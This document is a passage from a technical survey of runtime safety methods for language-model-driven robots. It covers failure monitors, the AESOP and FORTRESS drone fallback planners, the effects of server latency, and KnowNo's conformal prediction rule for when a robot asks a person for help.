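All of these monitors predict whether the robot will fail at its task, not whether it will hurt someone. A robot can fail harmlessly by dropping a plastic cup into the sink, or burn someone's arm while successfully bringing a pan to the table.

The second case may be common. In the December 2025 AEGIS tests, the completion and collision rates for π0.5 without the filter imply that the robot both completed the task and hit something in at least 40% of episodes. Engineers calibrating a monitor on successful runs would count those episodes as normal and set the threshold so that the monitor raised no alarm during most of them.

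The studies of these monitors counted completed and failed tasks, but none measured harm, such as injuries or the force of collisions. Gupta counted commands above a speed limit, but we can infer little about harm from that count without knowing what was in the robot's way. Few of the studies tested what the robot should do after an alarm. *SAFE* proposes stopping the robot or letting a person take over, but *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), which presents a recovery method for VLAs, notes that SAFE only detects failures.

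| Work | What the robot did with the score or alarm | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Steered the VLA after an alarm, using the predicted type of failure | More tasks completed on a real robot |
| Park and colleagues | Chose the candidate movement with the lowest failure score, without waiting for an alarm | Success rose from 83.4% to 87.4% in simulation |
| Mahato and Ren | Paused, repeated the last movement or ended the run | No success rates given |
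| Gupta | Reduced commands that exceeded the limits, without waiting for an alarm | No significant change in success |

Mahato and Ren describe their responses as simple tests, not as ways to recover. Pausing does not fix the cause of the problem if the camera is still blocked. When the robot paused briefly at each warning, the layer-16 probe raised about ten warnings per run with the rectangle in view, three times as many as without it. An arm on a table can at least pause, but a drone has to choose a fallback while still moving, which is the problem AESOP and FORTRESS address.

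## AESOP and FORTRESS, which choose a fallback while the robot is moving

A drone cannot stop instantly to wait for a language model's answer. At 5 m/s, it travels 7.5 m during a 1.5-second wait and may pass the last field where it could have landed. A drone with rotors can brake to a hover, but braking takes time and hovering drains the battery.

AESOP and FORTRESS, two systems from Stanford University and NVIDIA, handle the model's response delay differently. AESOP restricts the drone's path while the model is answering, so that every fallback the model can choose is still possible when the answer arrives. FORTRESS does the slow reasoning before any alarm, so that only quick calculations remain during an emergency.

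### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) introduces AESOP, which pairs a fast program with a slow one and is therefore named after the teller of "The Tortoise and the Hare". It works in four steps.

1. Before the flight, an object detector lists what the camera sees in ordinary scenes. A small language model turns each list into an embedding, a series of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and AESOP stores the results.
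2. During the flight, AESOP computes an embedding for each new scene and compares it with the stored ones. If nothing in the store is similar enough, it raises an alarm.
3. The alarm starts a larger language model, which receives a description of the scene and a list of recovery options, such as landing in a field. It either dismisses the anomaly or picks an option.
4. Until the answer arrives, the controller allows only movements that keep every option on the list within reach.

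The simplest anomaly score for a new embedding *e*, given stored embeddings *eᵢ*, is

$$s(e) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e}{\|e_i\|\,\|e\|}$$

The fraction measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, so the score is high when even the closest match is poor. In most tests, the threshold was the score that 95% of ordinary scenes stay below. Listing the objects and computing the embedding takes about 0.05 seconds on a computer small enough for a drone. The larger model runs on a remote server, where GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took almost 19.

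### Keeping every landing zone within reach

AESOP's controller plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again, a method called model predictive control. Each plan contains a normal path, numbered 0, and a recovery path for each option *i* in a set *Y*. The controller solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{x,\,u}\quad & C(x^0, u^0)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x^i_{k+1} = f(x^i_k, u^i_k),\quad x^i_k \in \mathcal{X},\quad u^i_k \in \mathcal{U} && \text{for every path}\\
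& x^i_{T+1} \in \mathcal{X}^i_R && \text{for every } i \in Y\\
& u^i_0 = u^0_0 && \text{for every } i \in Y\\
& u^i_k = u^j_k \ \text{ for } k \le K && \text{for all } i, j \in Y
\end{aligned}
$$

where *x* is the drone's state, *u* a command and *k* the time step. *C* is the cost of the normal path, such as the distance left to the destination, and *f* predicts how the drone moves. The sets $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ contain the permitted states and commands, and $\mathcal{X}^i_R$ is the recovery region for option *i*. *T* is the length of the plan, and *K* is the longest time the language model may take.

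The controller looks for the normal path that minimizes its objective function, on the condition that every recovery path ends in its own region by the end of the plan. All the paths begin with the same command, so carrying it out cannot rule out a recovery. The recovery paths also share every command for the first *K* steps. After an alarm, the drone can follow these shared commands for as long as the model needs and still be able to take any of the recovery paths. The controller keeps replanning during the wait, with *K* and *T* one step shorter each time, so the drone can still make some progress towards its destination.

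Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues prove that if this problem has a solution at the start, the drone always stays within its limits and always has at least one recovery option available. If the model picks an option after an alarm, the drone reaches that option's recovery region within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof uses induction, as in the Simplex architecture, and assumes the drone can stay in each recovery region indefinitely, as it can once it has landed.

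The delay in getting the model's answer shrinks the area from which the drone can recover. In one set of simulations, plans covered 4 seconds, the model had up to 1.5 seconds to answer, and the drone flew at up to 1.5 m/s along each axis. That left 2.5 seconds to reach the zone the model picked. In that time the drone could fly 3.75 m along one axis, compared with 6 m if the answer were instant. Two zones on opposite sides of the drone could therefore be at most 7.5 m apart, and less once acceleration and landing are included. If the model took 4 seconds or more, a 4-second plan would leave no time to reach a zone. On a real drone, the researchers allowed 4.3 seconds for the answer and planned 10 seconds ahead.

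### How the other controllers lost their landing zones

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues compared AESOP with two other controllers in 500 simulated flights. The drone could land in either of two fields, on a roof or in a car park. A dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment.

| Controller | Plans recoveries before an alarm | Allows for the model's delay | Reached the zone the model chose |
|---|---|---|---:|
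| Naive | No | No | 15% |
| Fallback-safe | Yes | No | 23% |
| AESOP | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The naive controller planned only a path to the destination and didn't plan a landing until the model's answer arrived. In one flight, the alarm came after 3 seconds, and the model's answer, to land in a field, came 1.5 seconds later. By then the drone had flown too far to reach the field, and it crashed outside the landing zones.

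The fallback-safe controller, an earlier design by three of the same researchers, always kept some recovery paths open. But it continued the mission while the model was answering, and as the drone moved, the planner replaced the paths to the fields with paths to the roof and the car park. By the time the model chose a field, the planner no longer had a path to one, and this drone crashed as well.

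The theorem predicts AESOP's 100% when its assumptions hold, and the simulation was built to meet them. The other two scores count only landings in the zone the model chose. In the example, just before the answer arrived, the fallback-safe controller could still have reached the roof or the car park, so a simple rule such as "if the chosen zone is out of reach, use another" might have saved many of its flights. AESOP avoids this mismatch between the chosen zone and the reachable ones by keeping the list of options fixed from the moment of the alarm.

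### What dismissing a harmless anomaly gives back

In the test on the real drone, the task was to land on a red box, with a blue box and a holding zone as alternatives. When another drone was already on the red box, AESOP diverted the drone to the blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, the drone hovered in the holding zone. In another flight, the detector raised an alarm about a keyboard on the ground, which was not in the earlier recordings. The drone slowed down, GPT-3.5 classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone sped up again and landed on the red box.

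Without the second model, AESOP would have to divert after every alarm. If 5% of ordinary scenes exceeded the alarm threshold, a drone making ten checks per second would divert every two seconds on average and rarely complete a delivery.

Some dismissals are wrong. On written descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might meet, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning recognised 89% of the dangerous ones and wrongly intervened for 10% of the harmless ones, compared with 82% and 28% for GPT-3.5. If 10 of 100 alarms were real, a drone with GPT-4's error rates would resume its flight after 81 of the 90 harmless alarms and carry on into about one of the ten dangers. With GPT-3.5's error rates, it would resume after about 65 harmless alarms and carry on into about two dangers. The real drone used GPT-3.5, which is less accurate but about six times as fast.

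Keeping options open also slows the robot down. The drone slows and descends during the wait, and when landing zones are far apart it may have to take a longer route to stay near them. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues do not measure the lost time. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) gives some idea of the effect with a driving system in which a language model chooses between traffic forecasts and the car relies on each choice until the next one. Lengthening the forecasts from 1 second to 12 reduced the average speed in simulation from 73.4 to 50.0 km/h. The car had no collisions at any setting, because it drove more cautiously as its instructions got older.

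### FORTRESS looks for somewhere to land

AESOP's engineers marked the recovery regions by hand, which would be impractical for a drone crossing a city. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, which is designed to find these regions itself. Engineers supply only general strategies, such as landing on empty flat roofs.

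While the flight is still normal, a vision-language model called Molmo marks suitable roofs in the camera image, and software converts the marked points into positions. A second model lists dangers that could arise in the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS then needs a quick way to tell whether a place matches one of these dangers. It embeds a description of what is near the position *x* and measures the distance *D* between that embedding and the embedding of the danger *φ*:

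$$\theta_\phi(x) = \Delta_\phi - D(\text{description of } x,\ \phi)$$

A positive value means the position is unsafe. FORTRESS uses descriptions of safe scenes to set the threshold Δ so that most of them lie further from the danger than Δ. It can therefore learn to avoid a fire without any record of a robot entering one.

When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, the planner searches for a path *τ* to one of the stored goals:

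$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\; \max_{h}\; \max_{x \in \tau}\; \theta_h(x)$$

where *h* runs over all the dangers and ordinary collisions. This judges a path by its single worst moment, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for a brief pass over a burning roof. If even the best path is unsafe somewhere, FORTRESS tries another goal or another strategy.

Ganai and colleagues tested the danger check on an ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. It accepted a ladder and a person separately, but flagged a person on a ladder as a possible "worker injury", since the robot could knock them off. The results depended heavily on which model computed the embeddings:

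| Check | Unsafe scenes recognised | Safe scenes accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 98% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 82% |
| Asking GPT-4o directly | 89% | 40% |
| Asking o3-mini directly | 95% | 80% |
| Asking o4-mini directly | 100% | 70% |

With the best embeddings, FORTRESS blocked far fewer safe places than the reasoning models but missed 18% of the hazards, whereas o4-mini missed none. The ranking changed on invented descriptions of road scenes, where OpenAI's embeddings did best. Engineers would have to repeat this test for each new kind of robot before trusting the check.

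In a simulated city, the drone had to land on a roof, and some roofs had people, fire engines or traffic cones on them. FORTRESS found and executed a safe plan in more than 90% of cases and failed only when every roof was unsafe. Ganai and colleagues compared it with adapted versions of two earlier systems, AESOP and Safe-Lang, which received the same landing goals and planner. The adapted AESOP stayed 2 m away from physical objects regardless of what they were, so its paths led to a rooftop party and past a fire engine. Safe-Lang normally relies on a person to say what is dangerous. The adapted version kept 4 m away from everything it detected and often found no path. The comparison did not test AESOP's main contribution, flying safely during the delay.

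The real drone faced five model roofs: one on fire, one under construction, one with parked cars, one bare and one with a garden. It landed on the garden. Timings from that drone show how much work FORTRESS moves out of the emergency:

| Step | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---:|
| Find landing goals | Before an alarm | 5.82 s |
| List possible dangers | Before an alarm | 3.68–15.65 s |
| Set the thresholds | Before an alarm | 3.91–5.43 s |
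| Check places for danger | After an alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan the path | After an alarm | 1.28 s |

At 5 m/s, a drone would still travel about 6.5 m during the last two steps. The proof that FORTRESS's path is safe applies only from the start of that path, so it does not cover those 6.5 m. A fast drone would need something like AESOP's shared trunk for that stretch.

Goals that FORTRESS prepared earlier can also go out of date, for example if people walk onto a roof that was empty. For this reason, and because its object detectors were unreliable at a distance, FORTRESS rechecked the scene and replanned every few metres during the simulated flights. Ganai and colleagues list moving obstacles and wind among the conditions that their fixed safety distances do not yet handle.

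### Robots that keep moving while a remote server computes

Delay affects robots even when there is no emergency. Many VLAs need more computing power than a robot can carry, so the robot sends its camera images to a server and receives a chunk of movements in return. While the server computes the next chunk, the robot can either pause or keep moving.

Pausing wastes time. In *vla.cpp* (2026), a UR10e arm carried out 25 movements in 1.25 seconds and then waited for the server to send more. As the round trip to the server rose from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds on slower hardware, the arm slowed from 17.7 movements a second to 5.0.

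A robot that keeps moving while it waits for the server acts on old images. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how latency affects tasks with moving targets. When the target moved at 0.1 m/s, a 100-millisecond delay cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% in the worst-affected task, although the target moved only one centimetre in that time. In another task, success fell from 86.5% to 74%. Tasks that need precision were affected most by old images, and those that need continuous motion by pauses. Moving while the server computes can recover some of the lost success, but it requires more frequent requests.

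The effect of delay on safety depends on whether the scene is familiar. In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) ran the VLA π0.5 through 4,000 simulated episodes with different delays and camera angles. They counted a safety violation whenever the arm moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm or pressed with more than 150 newtons on something it should not press.

| Camera | Violations, no delay | Violations, 400 ms delay |
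|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar angle | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Rotated by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

The delay added 3.5 percentage points with the familiar view and 37 with the rotated camera. In one episode, the arm completed its task safely with only the delay or only the rotated camera, but with both it swept across the table, knocked a bowl 19 cm and pressed on the table with 201 newtons of force. Testing delay only in a familiar scene would not have revealed this, nor would testing unfamiliar scenes in a simulator that pauses while the model computes. This is a problem for fallbacks that depend on a remote model, because robots need them mainly in unfamiliar scenes.

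A robot can keep moving through some delay if it has spare movements in a queue. In tests of *DynamicVLA* (2026), extra delay did little harm until the queue ran out, after which the robot had to wait and its success rate dropped. But if the gripper closes on nothing, the robot still makes the remaining movements as if it were holding the object. *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, a thesis from Gothenburg, describes a monitor that compares the gripper's command with its motor load and position. When it detects an empty grasp or a slip, the robot discards the queue, backs away and requests new movements based on a fresh image. In trials where a person deliberately caused empty grasps, this raised π0.5's success rate from 32% to 100%, and that of SmolVLA, a smaller model, from 40% to 82%.

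Other designs put the check on the robot itself. In *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), a program on the robot's side tests each movement from the server. If one fails, the program discards the rest of the chunk and either requests a new one or halts. The arm in *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) holds still when its motion drifts too far from the server's prediction.

A lost connection is harder to handle because the robot can no longer use the server. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) points out that the delay can also depend on where the robot drives. A delay measured beside the router is therefore a poor predictor of the delay at the far end of a warehouse. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a VLA that tolerates substantial delays, but the paper still considers a local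 fallback necessary for long disconnections.

### Matching the fallback to the robot

The main fallbacks have different requirements and weaknesses:

| Fallback | Suits | Needs | Can go wrong when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Wheeled robots, arms with an empty gripper | Enough room to brake | People walk into the robot, or it blocks an exit |
| Hover | Drones with rotors | Battery charge and a reliable position estimate | The battery runs low or the wind picks up |
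| Land | Drones | A clear surface within reach | The surface is on fire or people are on it |
| Retreat | Arms, wheeled robots | A clear path back | Someone has stepped in behind the robot |
| Put down the load | Arms carrying something | A suitable surface and a clear approach | The surface is too far away or the load tips over |
| Retry | Arms after a failed grasp | An undamaged object within reach | The robot repeats the same mistake |

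Stopping is the usual default, but it can make a two-legged robot fall over. A drone can hold its position only until its battery runs low, although AESOP's theorem assumes it can stay in the holding zone forever.

Retreating and retrying can work well for an arm. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, the arm retraced its movements when a detector predicted failure, and the unchanged VLA then tried again. This cut failures by 19–48% on a set of long simulated tasks. The method doesn't give the VLA a new strategy, so retrying won't help a robot that fails for the same reason every time.

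*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of fallbacks: a safe stop, then reversing to the last position where the robot had an acceptable action, then planning again with more candidates, and finally asking a person to take over. It also recommends reporting how often the robot reaches each stage, alongside its collision rate.

### When the answer comes late

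AESOP's guarantee assumes that the language model answers within *K* steps. To set that limit for the real drone, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 the same kind of query 500 times and chose 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of the answers. About one answer in 20 would arrive too late for the guarantee to apply, although none did in their flights. They leave open what the drone should do after a timeout. An obvious option is to choose a recovery path in advance, because all of them are still available when the time runs out.

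In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, Iqbal (2026) drops the assumption altogether. A wheeled robot uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to interpret a sign or a delivery request, which can take most of a minute on the robot's own computer. Meanwhile, the robot calculates how long it can keep following its current plan and still brake without getting too close to a wall or a pedestrian. When that time runs out, it brakes, whether or not the model has produced an answer. It follows a new plan only if the plan passes the same check in time. The safety margins are based on simulated pedestrians, so they may be too small for people who move differently.

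In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit anyone while it was moving. In one comparison, following the old plan until the deadline caused 64% fewer late arrivals than standing still until the model finished reasoning. But the simulated pedestrians never stepped aside, and in 23% of the main missions someone walked into the robot after it had stopped. Iqbal counts these contacts separately from the robot's own collisions. Real people usually walk around a stationary robot, but stopping still makes them partly responsible for safety.

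Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-Safe*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They had eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, steer a robot through busy simulated streets without a fast controller. The robot had 3.3 collisions per episode when the simulation paused for the model to decide, and 40.7 when it kept running. 84% of those 40.7 happened while the model was still deciding. The share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal without a safety violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. The two conditions used slightly different prompts, but that can hardly explain collisions that happened before the robot acted.

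More reasoning led to more collisions overall. At higher reasoning settings, collisions while the robot was moving fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per episode, but collisions while it waited for the model's response rose from 34.3 to 56.1. When Xu and colleagues raised Claude Fable's setting from medium to the highest one tested, its response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, and each decision then took the robot only 19 cm further along its route. Even with newer models, robots still need a controller that works without the model.

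A driving planner called *REINS* (2026) avoids waiting in another way. If it has no rule for a situation, the car immediately carries out a verified fallback without relying on GPT-4o, which writes a new rule in the background. Writing the rule takes about 1.6 seconds, and the rule helps only the next time a similar situation arises.

### When the alarm or the judgement is wrong

The robot also has to detect when it needs a fallback, and AESOP's detector can miss anomalies. Using MPNet, a model with only 110 million parameters, the detector correctly classified 93% of the written air-taxi scenes, compared with 86% for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 did worse partly because it had no record of what is ordinary for that robot.

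Images were harder for the detector to judge. In a driving simulator, the version with a larger embedding model, Mistral, was right 94% of the time when it received a correct list of the objects in view. When the list came from an object detector, accuracy fell to 70% at best. The simulator's artificial images confused the object detector and caused some of that drop, but a real camera also produces errors in poor light. On routes missing from the stored examples, false alarms rose from 5% to 19% of ordinary scenes, even with correct lists. FORTRESS has no detector of its own and relies on a monitor that engineers provide.

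Errors in the two stages compound. If a detector catches 95% of dangerous scenes and the language model recognises 89% of those, the drone responds to about 85% of the dangers. AESOP's theorem does not help with the remaining 15%, since it guarantees only that the drone can carry out the model's decision, even if that decision is to go to a roof full of people.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately the controller predicts the drone's motion. The controller's model left out the cushion of air that forms under the rotors near a surface, and the real drone jumped upwards before it landed on the blue box. This did no damage in a small test area.

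Iqbal measures how often the model's answers are wrong. The robot entered a closed corridor in about 25% of missions when Qwen3-4B answered immediately, and in 1% when it could reason without limit. Iqbal tested each setting over 1,500 missions, requiring statistical evidence that wrong decisions stayed below 5%, late arrivals below 10% and close calls below 3%. To pass the 5% limit, a setting needed a measured rate of about 3.5% or lower. When the robot's computer also had to process camera images, the shortest answers were wrong too often and the longest came too late. For signs, the only setting chosen in advance that passed was a limit of 256 tokens.

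## KnowNo and robots that ask a person when they are unsure

A robot at a kitchen counter can usually wait while it asks a person what to do, but deciding when to ask is difficult. If the robot asks about everything, it saves the person little work. If it asks only when the language model's stated confidence is low, it will miss many mistakes, because language models can give wrong answers with high confidence.

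KnowNo, a system from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, uses a statistical rule to determine when a robot asks a person for help. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The instruction doesn't specify which bowl, and the metal one could start a fire.

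### From an instruction to a short list

KnowNo works in four steps.

1. The planner receives the instruction, a list of the objects in view and a few worked examples. It writes four different actions that the robot could take next. Software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
2. The planner then receives the five options as a multiple-choice question, to answer with a single letter. Software reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter.
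3. Software discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose among the remaining options. If none of them is right, the person stops the robot.

The letters matter because a language model tends to give longer sentences lower probabilities, whatever they mean. In simulated tasks where the options varied most in length, the robot asked for help every time when the model scored whole sentences and 79% of the time when it scored letters.

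### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, which the failure monitors described earlier use to limit false alarms. In KnowNo, conformal prediction limits how often the short list leaves out the correct action.

Engineers first collect a calibration set, which consists of situations like those the robot will meet, each with the correct option marked by a person. Each situation gets a score:

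$$s = 1 - p(\text{correct option})$$

A high score means the model gave the correct option a low probability. Engineers then choose a permitted error rate *ε* and sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest. As with the monitors, the quantile $\hat{q}$ is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$.

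With 99 calibration cases and a permitted error rate of 15%, the position is 100 × 0.85 = 85, so $\hat{q}$ is the 85th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. The table shows invented probabilities for two instructions, with the options the robot keeps in bold.

| Option | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | "Put the bowl in the microwave" |
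|---|---:|---:|
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | **0.86** | **0.52** |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.03 | **0.34** |
| Plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| An option not listed here | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Given the clear instruction, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave. Given the vague one, it asks which bowl the person means.

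The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new situation comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are sorted. In 85 of those places it is no higher than $\hat{q}$, so the correct option is on the short list at least 85% of the time. If the person always picks the correct option when it is listed, the robot also chooses the right action at least 85% of the time.

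This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A model with poor judgement produces high calibration scores, which set a low threshold for keeping options. The lists of options are then longer, and the robot asks more questions.

The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. With any one set of 99 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 77% to 91%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and calibrated to a stricter error rate of about 11%, to be 99% sure that the true error rate stayed below 15%.

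For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration task by its worst step and applies the resulting threshold at every step. The guarantee then covers the whole task, not just each step separately.

### What the questions achieved

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with the language model PaLM 2 on two main physical setups. In one, a UR5 arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's tastes, but the planner knew only some of those tastes. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored or threw away items. Some of its instructions were vague, and some could be interpreted in a dangerous way.

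The main baseline, Simple Set, adds options to the list in order of probability, highest first, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. The researchers adjusted that total so that Simple Set and KnowNo planned equally well in simulation, which let them compare how many questions each method asked.

| Task and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
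| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | Adjusted | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | Adjusted | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help less often than Simple Set, but it still interrupted someone in nearly every sorting task. It asked at 58% of steps, compared with 72% for Simple Set. Without the adjustment, Simple Set would have asked at 87% of steps.

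In the kitchen, the model's first choice was correct in about 62 tasks out of 100, so about 38 needed correcting. KnowNo asked a person for help in 67, so at least 29 of its questions, more than two in five, would only have confirmed the model's first choice.

The kitchen robot also completed 76% of its tasks, below the target of 85%. KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of action but not the robot's movements, which succeeded about 86% of the time.

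Two other baselines prompted the model to say whether it was certain or to list the plausible answers itself, but neither gave the researchers a way to set an error rate. Another baseline asked the model the same question with 20 different prompts and counted the answers. It sometimes did well, but it took 20 times as much computing, and in some scenes none of the 20 answers was correct.

Changing the language model affected the number of questions more than the quality of the plans. GPT-3.5 favoured the options labelled D and E regardless of their content. With KnowNo, 87% of its plans for the kitchen tasks were still correct, but it needed help with 86% of the tasks.

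### Fewer errors, more questions

On a graph with the permitted error rate falling from left to right, the success rate and the share of tasks with a question would both rise. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in simulation as they lowered the rate from 25% to 1%. The bowl example shows the cause, again with invented scores:

| Permitted error rate | Score used | Options kept | Clear instruction | Vague instruction |
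|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75th, 0.60 | 0.40 and above | Acts | Acts |
| 15% | 85th, 0.80 | 0.20 and above | Acts | Asks |
| 5% | 95th, 0.93 | 0.07 and above | Asks | Asks |

At 25%, the robot guesses that the person means the plastic bowl. At 5%, it asks about even the clear instruction, because "next to the microwave" has a probability of 0.08.

How often the robot asks for help depends on how people word their instructions. At a permitted error rate of 15%, the simulated robot asked in 18% of tasks when the instructions used odd names for things, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. It asked in 69% when the instructions were vague about position and in 79% when they were vague about number.

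A very low error limit also requires many labelled cases, as it does for the monitors. With too few, the robot would have to keep every option and always ask. A limit of 1 in 20,000, as in the earlier scalding tea example, would require at least 19,999 labelled cases. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, so at that rate the labelling would take about 75 hours.

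### Where the guarantee stops

The 85% target is an average, so failures can be concentrated in one kind of task. If one instruction in 20 involves the microwave, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet the target.

In one of KnowNo's published successes, a person told the robot to put the soda in the drawer. There were two drawers, but only the top one scored above the threshold. The person did mean the top drawer, so the trial counted as correct. Ren and colleagues present it as an example of the model's bias towards top drawers. If someone kept soda in the middle drawer, the robot would repeatedly choose the wrong drawer without asking.

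Like the monitors' limit on false alarms, the guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, for example when a robot calibrated in an office kitchen moves to a hospital. Nothing in the calculation shows this, because the old threshold still produces a short list.

The correct action also has to be on the list. The option "not listed here" helps only if the model gives it a high enough probability. The list depends on the robot's description of the scene. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the vague instruction looks clear. In the sorting task, the detector had trouble telling peanut butter from a meat patty, and the researchers avoided putting such items in the same scene.

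Confident errors are the most dangerous because the robot acts on them without asking. If the model wrongly assigns 0.95 to the metal bowl, no other option can reach 0.20, so the robot goes ahead. When the list contains several wrong options, the person at least has a chance to stop the robot.

### What it costs to ask people

The guarantee assumes that someone answers every question correctly. The kitchen robot asks for help in 67% of tasks, so if people gave a wrong answer 5% of the time, its success rate would fall by about three percentage points.

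The larger problem is the time it takes to answer questions. Suppose one person supervises ten robots, each robot does 12 tasks an hour, and each question takes 30 seconds to answer. If the robots asked as often as KnowNo did in the kitchen, they would ask about 80 questions an hour, which would take the person 40 minutes to answer. With 15 robots, answering would take the whole hour, and some robots would have to wait whenever several asked at once.

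People are also busier at some times than others. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) describes earlier work on an office robot that estimated who was available before choosing whom to ask. In a hospital, the rule that assigns jobs to the robots also determines when they need staff to load or receive deliveries. The paper reports finding no earlier work that measured how such a rule spreads requests over busy and quiet periods.

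Most people help when a robot asks. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), participants agreed to most of the 216 requests they received. The few refusals came from people who didn't want the effort of pushing a stuck robot or didn't understand the request. But each person received only nine requests, so the study can't show how someone would respond to a fiftieth request in one day.

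Hesitation can also make a robot seem slow. *VADER* (2024) describes a user study that compared a robot that asked for help with one that never did. Participants were more likely to say that a robot had asked "in a timely fashion" when it had never asked at all, probably because the robot that did ask took so long to decide.

### Asking better questions

KnowNo's procedure is still in use. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) describes S-ATLAS, which extends it to teams of robots. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses the same kind of short list but fine-tunes the planner to work well with conformal prediction.

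Much of the later work tries to reduce needless questions. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) had the model reason about a task's ambiguity before the calibration step, and they report fewer needless questions with the guarantee intact. But the kind of reasoning matters. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model flagged ambiguity almost everywhere, and in some tests the robot asked for help nearly every time.

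Yuan and colleagues instead had the model list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning was, and judge the options under each one. Told to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", the model had to consider that the user might be left-handed. Their calibration also requires the short list to contain every acceptable option, which makes the robot less likely to guess the way KnowNo did with the drawer.

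Their system also does not assume, as KnowNo does, that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. It draws ten possible movements from the controller, predicts the outcome of each with a learned model and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then picks from the descriptions, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If only one movement passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, the robot asks what the user wants. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to guide the arm and learns from the correction.

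With Yuan and colleagues' method, people had to step in for 6% of the movement steps when a real arm placed cups in bins, compared with 10% when people watched and intervened as they saw fit, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its controller disagreed. The 6% counts each spoken question as a single step, however long the answer takes. Yuan and colleagues tested the method on diffusion policies, but it needs only a controller that can produce varied movements, so they expect it to work with VLAs.

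### Keeping the threshold up to date

Engineers can also adjust the threshold while the robot works. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, built ConformalDAgger, in which the robot predicts a range around each of its movements. Whenever a person shows it the correct movement, the width *q* of that range changes:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma}{p_t}(\text{err}_t - \alpha)$$

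Here *err* is 1 if the person's movement fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, *α* is the permitted error rate, and *γ* sets the size of the adjustment. Dividing by *p*, the probability of getting feedback at that step, compensates for the steps without feedback. If *α* is 10%, an error widens the range nine times as much as a correct prediction narrows it, so over time the range settles where about one prediction in ten is wrong. The robot asks for help when the range gets wide.

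In one test, a robot arm learned to wipe a line with a sponge in a straight stroke, and then its teacher switched to a zigzag. The robot asked for more help than a robot using an older method and learned the new stroke faster.

This guarantee doesn't require new situations to resemble old ones, but it holds only in the long run. The robot can make many mistakes before its average error rate reaches the promised level, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments last only a limited time.

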